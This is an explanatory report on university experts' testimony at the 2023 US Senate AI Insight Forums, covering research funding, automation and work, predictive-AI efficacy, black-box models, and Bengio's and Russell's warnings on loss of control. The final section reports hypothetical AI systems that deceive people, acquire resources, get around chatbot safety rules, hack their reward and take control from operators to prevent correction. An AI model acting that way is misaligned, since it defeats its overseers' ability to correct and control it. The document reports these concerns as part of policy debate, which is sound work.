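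Kofi Nyarko came from Morgan State University, a historically Black university in Baltimore. In *AI Insight Forum Remarks*, he asked Congress for AI teaching programmes and research centres at historically Black colleges and universities, and for laws on privacy and algorithmic transparency. He also warned against "simplistic calls" to win an AI race against "imagined opponents". Doerr, by contrast, had used figures on Chinese investment to argue that the United States risked losing its lead, and Schumer told reporters halfway through the forum that China would get ahead unless the government funded AI and worked with companies on things such as sharing data.

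Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is the one academic whose position at the forum is unknown. Senator Schumer's office posted no statement from him, and neither Miller nor Henshall quoted him. This gap matters because he was the only economist among the academics, and nobody else from a university was there to assess the investors' claims about growth.

### Whether anyone would talk about AGI

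Tegmark told FedScoop that the forum had been highly productive, but that there was "a great unwillingness" to discuss AGI or large-scale risks (*Sen. Chuck Schumer’s second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding*, 2023). He said that he was the only one who had really raised the subject, and that another speaker had explicitly said they shouldn't talk about it. He gave Henshall a similar account, comparing the experience to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore an approaching comet. He also told the Washington Examiner that lawmakers were acting too slowly on existential risks (*Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*).

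Other people's accounts mostly support him on how little time the subject got. Ylli Bajraktari, who ran the Special Competitive Studies Project, told FedScoop that the forum had focused on research funding, skilled workers and safeguards to stop AI from harming society. Senator Rounds recalled disagreements about large language models, privacy and who controls the data that companies train them on. Miller's list of topics includes the security risks of open models, bias and lost jobs, but not AGI. Schumer came closest in *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate’s Second AI Insight Forum*, where he briefly mentioned the risk that the technology "goes off the rails altogether".

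Nyarko's remarks are a partial exception. He asked for research into techniques that make AI systems "align with human values and behave as intended", and into how to control them, which is the same kind of research Tegmark wanted the government to fund. But it was one item in Nyarko's list, and he did not mention AGI or extinction, so Tegmark could fairly say that nobody else had raised those.

Only Tegmark described the other speaker's objection, and he did not name the person. Some guests may also have been silent because they thought the subject belonged elsewhere, rather than because they were unwilling to discuss it. Schumer had announced in June that one forum would be about doomsday scenarios, and this one was about innovation. Schumer said the guests at the first forum had been willing to bring up such scenarios.

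### Where the $32 billion came from

The guests came closest to full agreement on research funding. Schumer asked for another show of hands, this time on whether AI innovation would need significant federal funding. Venkatasubramanian told Henshall that every hand went up. In his closing remarks, Schumer put it at "almost all of the experts".

According to The Hill, Schumer also said that $32 billion was the minimum funding anyone had talked about, and that even the Republicans in the room agreed. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body whose final report in 2021 recommended that the government double its spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026. After the forum, Rounds gave the remaining steps as $8 billion in the next year, $16 billion in the year after that and then $32 billion,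 which adds up to $56 billion over three years.

Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the commission, attended the first forum, where one guest proposed the $32 billion. Bajraktari, its former executive director, attended the second, and Doerr's statement quoted the commission's recommendation word for word. The forums therefore gave an existing proposal more support, and the four senators later included it in their roadmap. But the commission had settled on the amount before ChatGPT existed, so it was not an estimate of what the guests' own proposals would cost.

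Schumer's prepared remarks and Doerr's quotation both apply the $32 billion figure to all non-defence AI research. FedScoop, however, quoted Schumer as saying that the National AI Research Resource, a proposed shared pool of computing power and data, needed at least that much. The resource was only one of the things the money might pay for.

Academics had clear reasons to support the idea. Doerr noted that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, while a typical public university, by his figures, spent $5.7 million a year on its whole computer science department. Researchers who wanted to study the largest models needed either public computing power or a company's permission. Several also had projects that federal money could support. Forlizzi already had a National Science Foundation grant for the hotel research, Nyarko wanted new research centres, and Tegmark wanted work on safety.

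Companies had just as much to gain. Universities train the people companies hire, and publicly funded research produces ideas that companies can use without paying for them. Start-ups could also use the shared computers. Unlike a licence or a liability rule, a research budget does not require a company to do anything. Schumer had said after the first forum that guardrails might be needed "even more" than money for innovation, but after the second the hosts had a yearly schedule for the money and no comparable plan for guardrails. Rounds suggested oversight by a body like ASTM, which publishes voluntary technical standards, and thought it could act as a "good referee".

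The agreement also covered only the total amount of spending. Bajraktari warned that the government could not spend so much all at once, and wanted the money to go through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and NASA. Guests also had different purposes in mind for the shared computers. Venkatasubramanian supported them because only a few companies could afford to build AI. Henshall described the bill to create them, the CREATE AI Act, as a way to help academic researchers keep pace with industry. Doerr wanted businesses of all sizes to be eligible too, which would have meant universities sharing the computers with some of the companies they were trying to keep up with.

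## November 2023: work, automated decisions, privacy and black-box models

Half of the 20 university researchers at the forums spoke in November 2023, at five sessions on work, high-impact uses of AI, elections, privacy and transparency. Most of them discussed software that employers, hospitals, courts and banks already used. The economist Anton Korinek also asked the senators to plan for AGI.

The sessions on work and on high-impact uses both took place on 1 November. The audience was mostly staff because the Senate was voting on amendments to a spending package that day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* (2023).

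### Helping workers or replacing them

An employer can use AI to take over a worker's tasks or to help the worker do them better. Acemoglu (2023), an economist at MIT, argued in *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum* that companies were heading towards replacement and surveillance, and that government could change their direction. He estimated that automation accounted for about 50–70% of the increase in wage inequality between demographic groups in the United States. The estimate covers industrial robots, other machinery and software, nearly all of it older than generative AI. He had less evidence about AI itself. In the late 2010s, the workplaces with the most tasks that AI could automate were among the first to adopt it, and they cut back on hiring at the same time.

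Acemoglu disagreed with people who expected AI to reduce inequality because it would automate well-paid office jobs this time. He argued that accountants and financial analysts who lost work would compete with less-skilled workers for other jobs, which would hurt those workers too. He also doubted that automation would make the economy productive enough to compensate them, because AI could do only some of the tasks people do, and there was little to gain from automating those that people already did quite well.

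Acemoglu's alternative was AI that gives workers better information. An electrician facing a rare fault, for example, could use a tool that suggests what to check based on records of similar cases. Several studies had already found that generative AI raised productivity when companies used it this way. Acemoglu gave three reasons why most of the industry was doing something else: companies wanted quick cost savings, the largest technology firms made their money from automation and advertising, and developers measured progress by how closely AI matched people.

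He proposed four changes:

- The government would fund research into tools that complement workers, perhaps through a new agency modelled on the National Institutes of Health.
- Congress would tax labour and equipment more equally.
- New laws would clarify who owns data, so that companies had a reason to invest in better data.
- The federal workplace safety agency could regulate surveillance at work.

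In support of the tax proposal, Acemoglu put the tax burden on labour at 25–30% and the net burden on equipment and computers at about 5%. If both taxes simply add to the cost, a worker who costs $100 before tax costs $125 to $130 after it, while software that costs $100 before tax costs $105. The software could therefore be roughly a fifth more expensive than the worker before tax and still be cheaper after it. Real tax rules are more complicated, but the example shows how a company could save money by automating a job that a person does more efficiently.

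Robert Atkinson, who ran the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, attended the same forum and disagreed with much of this. He listed his objections the next day in ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With in the US Senate AI Insight* (2023). He named no speakers, but several of the claims he disputed match Acemoglu's. On tax, he replied that companies can deduct wages immediately but must spread the deductions for machinery over years. His reply concerns the timing of deductions, whereas Acemoglu was comparing the total tax burden, including payroll taxes, which a company doesn't pay on a machine.

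Atkinson had a better argument about history. Inequality fell in the 1950s and 1960s, when automation was raising productivity fastest, and grew after 1980, when productivity rose less than half as fast. This is the opposite of what we would expect if automation causes inequality. Acemoglu's statement contains an answer, which is that companies in those earlier decades also created new tasks and trained people to do them. The two men therefore disagreed about what else has to happen for automation to raise wages, a question senators could not have settled in two hours.

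Atkinson also thought that a preference for helping workers over replacing them would have left the country with elevator and telephone operators. Acemoglu was not asking Congress to forbid automation, so this objection does not fully apply to his proposal. But he did want officials to pick out research that helps workers, which he conceded is hard to do in the abstract. He suggested starting with education, health care and skilled trades.

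### Korinek's three scenarios

Acemoglu counted the pursuit of AGI among the things that distracted companies from making useful tools. Korinek (2023), in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, thought that companies might achieve it. He noted that developers had increased the effective computing power behind the leading systems about tenfold every year for a decade, by using more computing power and finding more efficient training methods. Another five years at that rate would multiply it by 100,000. Korinek expected the trend to last at least several more years and said that nobody knew how it would affect AI's capabilities.

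Korinek argued that if an AI system can do an hour of a person's work for $5, no employer has a reason to pay a person much more than $5 for it. Wages for any work AI can do would therefore tend to fall towards the cost of running the AI. Capable robots would extend this to physical work. Some jobs would survive because people prefer a human or society decides that a human should do them, but he doubted there would be enough to keep wages where they are.

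Many economists reply that people have always found new jobs when machines took the old ones. At the same forum, Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called fears of technological unemployment "overblown" (Strain (2023), in *AI Insights Forum*), though he expected generative AI to profoundly change what workers do. Korinek accepted the history but answered that every new job so far has combined abilities people already had, so a machine with all of those abilities could do the new jobs too. This seems right if AI ever gains all of those abilities, but we cannot tell from the historical record whether it will.

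Korinek therefore described three scenarios to the senators and wanted policies that would work in all of them.

| Scenario | Progress in AI | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Like steam power or electricity | AI automates some tasks and creates new opportunities for workers |
| Baseline | AGI in 20 years | Machines can do all work tasks, and the economy can grow without human labour |
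| Aggressive | AI does all cognitive work within 5 years | Office workers lose their jobs sooner than manual workers, because robots lag behind |

He gave each of the three scenarios a probability of at least 10% and said he was highly uncertain. Those minimums add up to only 30%, so they do not show which scenario he thought most likely. His case for preparing does not depend on that, because even a 10% chance that most people lose their main source of income within five years would justify some planning.

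A universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, was the hardest policy to fit to all three scenarios. Korinek thought a large UBI would be a mistake in the historical scenario, because existing welfare programmes reach people in need at a lower cost. In the AGI scenarios, he thought leaving economic institutions unchanged would probably lead to mass impoverishment. He proposed a "seed UBI" that would pay a nominal amount for now. The government would build the payment system early, since that takes a long time, and payments would rise automatically if AI began to replace work on a large scale.

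The automatic increase is the difficult part, because Congress would have to choose in advance which measure triggers it, and unemployment caused by an ordinary recession could at first look like unemployment caused by automation. Korinek left such details to a commission and an operational plan, and asked the Senate to order both. The commission, made up of AI experts and economists, would examine how each scenario would affect jobs, the welfare system and tax revenue. The Treasury and the health department would have 12 months to write the plan, which would cover who would qualify, where the money would come from and how payments would adjust to the pace of automation.

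Korinek presented this as part of alignment. Guests at earlier forums had said that AI should pursue human goals, and he argued that it would be a significant alignment failure if AI impoverished people without giving them another source of income.

Later evidence doesn't yet show which of Korinek's scenarios is right. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), witnesses at a Senate hearing in July 2026 agreed that AI was changing people's tasks more than replacing workers, although they were concerned about entry-level hiring. Korinek had predicted such a "honeymoon period", in which AI makes office workers more productive and few lose their jobs, and had warned that it could end abruptly. The hearing also covered a bill to improve the government's forecasts of how AI affects work, which is a small part of what he wanted the commission to do.

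### Employers and unions

The employers at the workforce forum expected AI to change jobs greatly but eliminate few. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hyams (2023) reported research by Indeed, the job site he ran. Its economists took 2,600 skills from more than 55 million job listings and rated how well generative AI could perform each skill. They rated AI good or excellent at 80% or more of the skills in nearly 20% of jobs, and good at 50% to 80% of the skills in another 45%. Hyams concluded that AI would affect virtually all jobs but fully replace few.

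He repeated the point two years later, telling an audience that AI could not perform every skill in any single job (Fortune, 2025). He added that AI might still replace workers. An employer can cut staff even if software can't do a whole job. If it does half the work of ten people, five may be enough, unless customers start buying more. Figures of this kind also reflect what AI could do in the year they were collected, so they cannot rule out Korinek's faster scenarios.

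Accenture (2023), a consulting firm that helps companies adopt AI, was more confident. It said that 62% of working time involves language, but still answered the question of whether machines will take all our jobs with "a resounding no". In one example, it divided customer service into 13 tasks. AI could fully automate four and help people with five, while people would keep doing the other four. AI could, for instance, summarize each call so that the employee could move on to the next customer sooner. Accenture also identified five new tasks that staff might take on.

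The Communications Workers of America worked with researchers at Cornell and McMaster universities to survey nearly 3,000 call-centre workers in the union about AI tools they had already used, according to Salaam's *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. Most said that automated feedback on their calls had made their work more stressful. The survey also linked AI tools to faster work, closer monitoring and lower job satisfaction. However, tools that helped staff find product information or learn new skills made them more satisfied.

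The survey was perhaps the best evidence at the forum for Acemoglu's distinction, because it compares, within the same industry, tools that guide workers with tools that inform them. The size of the effect is uncertain because the respondents were all union members reporting their own impressions. The survey also casts doubt on Accenture's example. Moving to the next call sooner benefits the company and the waiting customer, but the union had negotiated contracts that guarantee time between calls because staff need it to finish their work.

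Mastercard said it used AI to analyse what its employees thought and felt about the company, and to give them personalised advice on how often to hold meetings. It presented this as support for their well-being. Acemoglu and the unions would have wanted to discuss this use. Mastercard also warned against letting AI worsen inequality by accident, but proposed no law to prevent that.

The unions had a clear demand, which was the right to negotiate before an employer brings in AI:

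- The **Communications Workers** wanted federal labour law to make AI a mandatory subject of bargaining. Their president, Claude Cummings Jr., told the senators that union contracts were an essential safeguard, according to CWA, as the union calls itself.
- **UNITE HERE**, the hotel workers' union, wanted Congress to make it easier to form unions. UNITE HERE (2023) had won contract terms on new technology for more than half of its members, and had used them at over 100 workplaces. In several cases it took a strike or the threat of one.
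- **National Nurses United** wanted the right to bargain over the decision to use AI as well as its effects. Castillo (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, also asked Congress to make hospitals and developers prove that a system is safe and effective before they use it on patients.

A tax or research grant, as Acemoglu proposed, affects which tools companies develop, while a bargained contract affects how one employer uses an existing tool. UNITE HERE's example shows why the contract matters. Outside vendors supplied the software that sends housekeepers back and forth between floors, but hotel managers chose its settings. One housekeeper with 11 rooms to clean had to change floors four times. Jodi Forlizzi had described this software to the senators a week earlier.

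In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, Schumer (2023) told the guests he thought they could all agree that AI was a real and pressing risk to workers, although Strain and Atkinson plainly had not agreed. His main conclusions were that the country needed guardrails, technical education and more immigration by scientists and engineers, and they did not include Korinek's commission or Acemoglu's tax reform.

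### Products that do not work for anyone

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the afternoon forum that much of the AI used to make decisions about people is predictive. It estimates whether a patient will fall ill, a borrower will repay or a defendant will commit another crime. In 2023 most of it used simple statistics and had little in common with ChatGPT. In *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI*, Narayanan (2023) argued that such tools fail in ways better software cannot fix, because the outcomes depend on later events. Whether someone repays a loan, for example, may depend on whether they lose their job, which isn't known when the prediction is made.

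His leading example was a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before independent researchers tested it and found an accuracy of 63%, compared with the 76–83% Epic had originally claimed. These percentages measure how often the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, not the share of patients it gets right. Random scores would get 50%, so 63% is a poor result.

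Castillo had cited the same tool in her statement for the morning forum, adding that it missed more than 67% of sepsis cases. Seth Hain of Epic, the company whose product Narayanan was criticising, was also a guest at the afternoon forum. Reports of the discussion don't include a reply.

Narayanan put the accuracy of tools that predict crime at about 70%, and a formula with only two variables, age and number of previous arrests, does equally well. He had found no peer-reviewed evidence that any automated hiring tool worked.

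This is a different fault from bias. A biased tool performs worse for some groups than for others, or treats them unfairly, and a developer may be able to correct it. A tool that picks job applicants at random could pass a discrimination audit because it treats every group alike, but it would be useless. Narayanan asked Miller about hiring tools, "do they work for anyone?" He pointed out that auditors had examined two leading tools for bias without checking whether they could identify good employees.

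The two faults can also occur together. Hospitals used a tool from the company Optum to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, and because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, it gave Black patients lower priority than equally sick white patients. The hospitals blamed Optum. Optum replied that the tool predicted costs accurately, as intended. The tool worked, but hospitals were using it for the wrong purpose, and it would have passed an efficacy test based only on costs.

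Narayanan's main proposal was for regulators to set standards for efficacy as well as fairness. Companies would have to publish how well their products work, which might drive out what he called "snake oil". Outside auditors would keep testing a product after its release. He also wanted policymakers to consider a minimum level of performance for particularly consequential decisions.

He left each sector to set that level, which would be hard. A sepsis tool with a score of 63% might still help a hospital that has nothing better, but it would do harm if nurses relied on it and stopped checking for sepsis themselves. It would make more sense to compare a product with what people would otherwise use, such as a doctor's judgement or the two-variable formula. His argument about unknowable futures is very convincing for a crime that someone might commit in two years, but less so for sepsis, since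 a patient may already show early signs that a better tool could detect.

He also proposed public lists of the systems agencies use, a right to have a decision explained and to contest it, and stricter rules for what the government buys. He argued that none of this needed a new regulator, because agencies that know hospitals or banks would write better rules for them. Max Tegmark largely agreed about narrow tools like these, since he wanted a new authority only for general-purpose AI.

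### Disclosure and outside inspection

Julia Stoyanovich of New York University had found evidence of the same fault in hiring software. A tool might rate an applicant differently depending on whether the résumé arrived as a PDF or as plain text. Stoyanovich called New York City's law on such tools a good first step that left out the main question. The law required employers to tell applicants about the software and have it audited for bias, but it did not require anyone to show that the software worked or to explain a rejection.

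Stoyanovich wanted Congress to require public disclosure wherever AI affects decisions about people, starting with the federal government. The notice would state what a system is for and how its developer had checked that it does this. She knew from experience that disclosure can be useless. New York's education department uses a random number to decide which children get priority at popular middle schools. After pressure from parents, it began to release the numbers, but as strings of 32 letters and digits in hexadecimal, a notation that counts in sixteens. Her son's began with "a5", which is 165 out of a possible 256, or roughly the 65th percentile, a figure the department could have given parents instead.

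Her second request was money for research and teaching on responsible AI, a field that combines computer science with law and social science. Four companies, including OpenAI and Google, had just announced a fund of over $10 million for academic safety research, which she called negligible compared with their worth. She also thought companies should not lead this work, and likened letting them do so to leaving climate research to oil companies. She suggested a tax on high-impact AI, similar to a carbon tax, to pay for research, education and regulation. The tax would give universities money that didn't depend on a company's goodwill. However, her main point was that most AI systems are high-impact, so it is hard to say who would be exempt.

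Disclosure depends on companies telling the truth or on someone checking what they say. Surya Mattu, who led the Digital Witness Lab at Princeton, had spent a decade doing such checks as a journalist. In his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Mattu (2023) explained that he used ordinary browser tools made for testing websites to see where a page sends its visitors' data. He and his colleagues found that a third of top hospitals' websites had sent patient data to Facebook. Tax-filing sites and the federal student aid application had similarly leaked data.

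A federal health privacy law, HIPAA, should have prevented the hospital leaks. Mattu concluded that a rule does little if no outsider can see whether companies obey it. Browser tools will not be enough for AI, because much of the processing happens on a company's own computers. He proposed an "inspectability API". An API is a standard way for one program to get data from another. This one would let people export their own data from a service and share it with researchers or journalists. It could also tell them when AI was making a decision about them, and which of their data a company was using to train its models.

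Mattu acknowledged that the details needed more research. An export of one person's data would not reveal how a model reaches its decisions, but data from thousands of people might show a pattern, such as a lender refusing similar applicants in different neighbourhoods. He told Miller that he wished the forum had spent more time on consent, and that the lack of a comprehensive federal privacy law made this harder.

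Another guest, Hoan Ton-That, also drew complaints mainly about consent. He ran Clearview AI, which critics accused of using people's faces without permission in its facial recognition software. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future told the Washington Examiner that inviting the company was "like inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety". Ton-That reportedly told the forum that Ukraine had used the software to identify Russian soldiers and that investigators had used it to find child abusers. A labour leader answered that similar tools had been used to identify protesters and monitor workers. Several people in the room told Miller that Ton-That had received a notable amount of time.

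His examples address whether facial recognition is useful, while Mattu was concerned about whether the people in the database had agreed to be there. Narayanan's efficacy standard would have done little to restrain Clearview if its software works as well as Ton-That said, because a tool can be accurate even if the people in its database didn't consent.

The lenders also spoke mainly about benefits. Capital One said it had shared what it learned about using AI responsibly to support its customers. Miller pointed to research showing that automated lending can discriminate severely, the subject that Dominique Harrison had no time to return to. Two federal credit laws already require lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down. This was one of the rules Narayanan wanted to extend, and he cited the laws as a model for other industries. Banks have used predictive models under these laws,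 which weakens the claim that a duty to explain would make such models impossible.

### Privacy, liability and the problem with general rules

Alex Stamos of Stanford was the only university researcher at the elections forum on 8 November, and Miller does not report what he said. The guests Miller did quote spent much of their time on labels for AI-generated content. Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League, a civil rights group, objected that labelling does not prevent all the harm. Adobe had marked fake images of the war in Gaza as synthetic when it licensed them, but she said they could still do damage once they spread online.

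The forum on privacy and liability followed that afternoon. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, warned that companies might use personal data to manipulate people emotionally, and that AI could replace friends. Most guests agreed that the country needed a privacy law. They found liability harder, because a single product may involve one company that supplies the data, another that trains the model and a third that builds the application. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Miller that most guests wanted to hold whichever company was best placed to prevent the harm responsible for it.

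Courts need a good deal of legal detail to apply that principle. Ganesh Sitaraman, the law professor from Vanderbilt University, was there to discuss such questions, but Miller's account of the debate quotes advocates and industry groups, not him. Much of the debate was about whether Section 230's protection for websites should cover generative AI. Many guests thought it shouldn't, but Daniel Castro of ITIF compared a chatbot to a search engine and wanted Congress to extend the protection.

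Zachary Lipton, who taught machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, thought the whole discussion was too general and warned of a "curse of generality". He compared telling developers to make AI safe and unbiased to passing a law requiring people to be good. He thought a general rule would be either empty or wasteful, because a medical tool and a film recommendation carry different risks for different people.

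He was just as wary of rules that specify the wrong thing. The new executive order defined some models partly by their number of parameters, but he thought a model with a tenth as many might soon perform equally well. He considered "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, good practice but too vague for a law, calling it "more a 'vibe' than a concrete practice".

Lipton compared liability for two uses of a medical chatbot. In the first, the chatbot diagnoses a patient and its treatment plan takes effect without a doctor. He held that those who develop and deploy the system must bear all the liability in that case. In the second, a doctor asks the chatbot for possible diagnoses and makes the decision. He saw little difference between this and a doctor searching the web, and courts seldom hold Google responsible for malpractice.

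Abridge, where Lipton also worked, makes software that drafts clinical notes for doctors. A rule that reduces a developer's liability whenever a doctor makes the final decision would suit such a company. That doesn't make the rule wrong, but evidence from the week before counts against it. Toronto used an AI tool to predict when the water at a beach was safe. On most days when the city declared the water safe, it was not. According to Narayanan, the tool's makers had not intended anyone to rely on it alone, but officials never questioned its recommendations. Castillo complained that hospitals and developers cited nurses' right to overrule software as a reason to hold nurses liable, while limiting their ability to understand how the software worked.

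Lipton's test would handle these cases better if it were based on how much control people have in practice. A doctor with ten minutes to check a list of diagnoses is in a different position from a nurse whose manager expects her to follow the recommendation on her screen. His statement refers to the level of control a person retains, so he might accept this change. But courts would then have to look at how a hospital works, and a company could no longer limit its liability just by telling users to check the results.

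On privacy, Lipton was mostly concerned with ordinary security, such as who can open a patient's record. He also described a new risk, that a model might memorise a record during training and repeat it to someone else. He said this had been somewhat rare, and recommended testing for it and removing patients' identities from the data before training. National Nurses United did not trust removing identities to protect patients, since other details can often reveal who they are, and wanted Congress to require consent even for data without names.

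Participants also discussed open models, with less conflict than Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation had expected. A week earlier, Mozilla had published a statement calling it naive or even dangerous to think that only tight private control could protect society. Narayanan, Deborah Raji and Alondra Nelson had signed it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Tegmark had disagreed at the second forum about who should be allowed to build advanced AI, and the three signatories' position was closer to Venkatasubramanian's.

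### Rudin's rule for black-box models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed a rule on black-box models at the forum on transparency and copyright on 29 November. People cannot follow the reasoning of these models, either because they are too complicated or because their owners keep them secret. Rudin told Miller that she wanted a law under which "no black box model should be used" for high-stakes decisions "unless you can't create an equally accurate interpretable model", meaning one that people can understand.

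Suppose a court deciding whom to release before trial has bought a secret risk score that achieves 70% on the measure Narayanan used. The formula based on age and previous arrests also achieves about 70%. Under Rudin's rule, the court would have to switch to the formula or to something equally open. A defendant could then check the age and arrest count, and a lawyer who found a wrong arrest count could have it corrected and the score recalculated. With the secret score, the same mistake might keep someone in jail without anyone noticing. If the secret score reached 80% and nobody could build an open model to match it, the court could keep using it.

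The rule is about choosing between models and doesn't guarantee a good one. If 70% is too low to justify keeping a person in jail, the formula is no more acceptable than the secret score, so a court would also need something like Narayanan's minimum standard.

Many companies instead offer software that explains a black box's decisions afterwards. Lipton had told the senators three weeks earlier that the popular methods for this generally contradict each other and have failed most tests with human users. He concluded that laws should not require any particular technique. But his criticism also supports Rudin, because an interpretable model doesn't need a separate explanation that may be wrong. A week after her forum, the investor Martin Casado claimed that the industry had already solved the black-box problem.

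Narayanan took a position between the two. He agreed that simple models can often match complex ones, but he wanted policy to encourage simple models rather than ban complex ones. He also thought that outsiders could learn what matters about a black box from how its makers built it and how it behaves. Mike Capps of Howso was closer to Rudin's position and wanted regulators to demand full transparency for decisions that affect people's lives, according to WRAL TechWire. Howso would benefit from such a rule because it sells AI that can show which data led to each answer.

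The main reason to allow black boxes is that they may be more accurate. A patient may well prefer a model that finds more tumours to one that a doctor can follow. Rudin addresses this in the rule itself, which applies only where an interpretable model is equally accurate. She told Miller that there is no reason to use the black box in those cases.

It is still hard to find out whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Nobody can prove that one is impossible, and a company that sells black boxes has little reason to search hard for a replacement. When AI companies made a similar claim about copyright, saying that they could not train their models without enormous amounts of data, Rudin answered that "they just don't know how to do it". A regulator could test a company's claim that no interpretable model would be as accurate by giving independent researchers the same data and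 a fixed time to build one. For this to work, hospitals and courts would have to find a way to share sensitive records safely.

Because of the exception, the rule would barely affect large language models, since nobody has built an interpretable system that can do the same work. It would still affect many of the predictive tools that Narayanan criticised, because simple models often perform as well.

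For generative AI, Rudin wanted the law to require anyone who provides information to give its source, so that people could tell where a text or an image came from. Without that, she expected disinformation and bullying to spread on a massive scale. She also asked for academic access to the algorithms that recommend content on social media, and for a government-backed certificate for every company that holds biometric data such as face scans. This would have applied to Clearview, although the certificate's value would depend on whether companies had to obtain people's consent to qualify.

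## December 2023: Bengio and Russell on loss of control

Cynthia Rudin's rule on black-box models would barely have affected large language models. On 6 December, a week after her forum, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell told the senators in writing that such models might lead to AI systems more capable than humans, and that they feared people would lose control of those systems. Both wanted developers to show that a powerful system was safe before releasing it. Bengio wanted evidence of this even before the developer finished training it.

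Russell had worked on AI for over 40 years, and for the last ten had mostly studied how people could keep control of it. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for helping to develop deep learning, the method behind most modern AI.

### What they had told the Senate in July

Bengio and Russell had already made much of their case in public. On 25 July 2023, both testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee alongside Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists five senators as present. About as many attended the eighth forum, but the July witnesses spoke under oath, and the senators' questions to them are public.

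All three witnesses supported outside tests or audits of powerful models. Amodei warned that the science of testing was "in its infancy", and that a developer could not easily find everything bad a model might do without first releasing it widely. He expected at least one model to pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe, so he agreed with Russell that the government needed a way to recall models.

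Near the end, Senator Josh Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do immediately. Russell called for creating a new agency and removing from the market any system that breaks certain rules. Bengio wanted the country to invest as much in safety as in making AI more capable. Amodei called for testing and auditing, and did not mind whether a new or existing agency ran them.

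Russell repeated the core of this testimony at the forum almost unchanged. He left out some proposals, such as a right to know whether you are talking to a machine, and referred the senators to the earlier text. Bengio kept his proposals to register advanced models, restrict access to them and set up a network of laboratories. He added an off-switch that a regulator could trigger, and made the developer's duty to prove safety his main recommendation.

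### Russell's argument about objectives

*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) defined a machine as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, a definition that AI researchers borrowed from philosophy and economics. People normally supply the objective, such as checkmate in chess or a destination in a navigation app, and the machine finds a way to reach it. The machine does not have to be conscious; a chess program beats a human because it is more competent at chess. Russell thought competence was the danger in AI generally.

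Things go wrong when people specify the wrong objective. Russell called this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. His present-day example was the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its objective is to get clicks. It can get more by showing people what they like, but also by gradually changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict.

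Russell told the senators in both July and December that these systems learn to manipulate people and polarise societies. His evidence in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) was limited to theoretical analysis and simulations. He complained that social media companies' secrecy had prevented large-scale experiments. The example illustrates the problem well, but it was still a hypothesis.

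A more capable system could do far more harm in pursuit of a wrong objective. It could foresee that people would try to interfere and prepare by deceiving them or acquiring resources. It would not need a robot body, because AI systems could already send emails, buy goods online and hire people.

Russell considered language models worse than the Midas case because nobody knows what their objectives are. Developers train them to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, to sell things or to win office. In July, Russell suggested that a model might learn these goals as "modes", much as a multilingual model learns to write in one language at a time. Something in a conversation could then activate one, he suggested. He cited an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. It kept returning to the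 subject when he tried to talk about garden rakes. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts.

The chatbot behaved as if it had a goal. It may instead have been continuing a kind of love story that appears many times in its training text, with no aim that would outlast the conversation. That explanation is much less worrying, but nobody could look inside the model and tell which was right. This uncertainty is enough for Russell's argument, which requires only that developers don't know what objectives their models have.

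Russell told the July hearing that more data and computing power were unlikely to be enough by themselves to turn language models into AGI, and that several breakthroughs were missing, such as a way to plan over long periods. But he thought it foolish to rely on those breakthroughs being far off. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", and the next morning Leo Szilard read about the remark, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that moving further towards AGI with so little understanding of how to control it was an unacceptable risk.

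### Bengio's two problems

In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio began with alignment, writing that no one knew how to create advanced AI that reliably follows its developers' intent. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), for the July hearing, he had compared this problem to writing a contract. A company that hires another cannot list every circumstance that might arise, so the contractor can follow the letter of the agreement but defeat its purpose. An AI system might likewise understand what its developers meant but do only what they specified.

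His other concern was the concentration of power. Even a fully controlled AI system would be dangerous if its owners used it to dominate an economy, a country or a war. Solving alignment would not prevent this and could make it worse, because an obedient system is more useful to a would-be dictator.

Bengio described three ways in which an AI system could end up with a harmful goal:

1. **Someone asks for it.** A person could tell a powerful system to put its own survival first. Bengio wrote that some AI researchers had publicly said they wanted such systems to replace humanity, and he thought that acting on this should be a crime.
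2. **Training does not work reliably.** Developers try to give a model good goals and safety rules, but they have no dependable method for it. Researchers had already found ways around the rules in leading chatbots.
3. **The system treats the reward as the goal.** A very capable model might start to pursue the reward that developers use in training, and take control from its operators so that it can supply its own. An employee whose pay depends on a sales figure could similarly break into the accounts and change the figure.

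Bengio called the last of these reward hacking. Researchers also use the term for much milder cases, such as a program that passes a test without doing the task. In the extreme case, operators who noticed the problem would try to correct it, so the system would have a reason to stop them.

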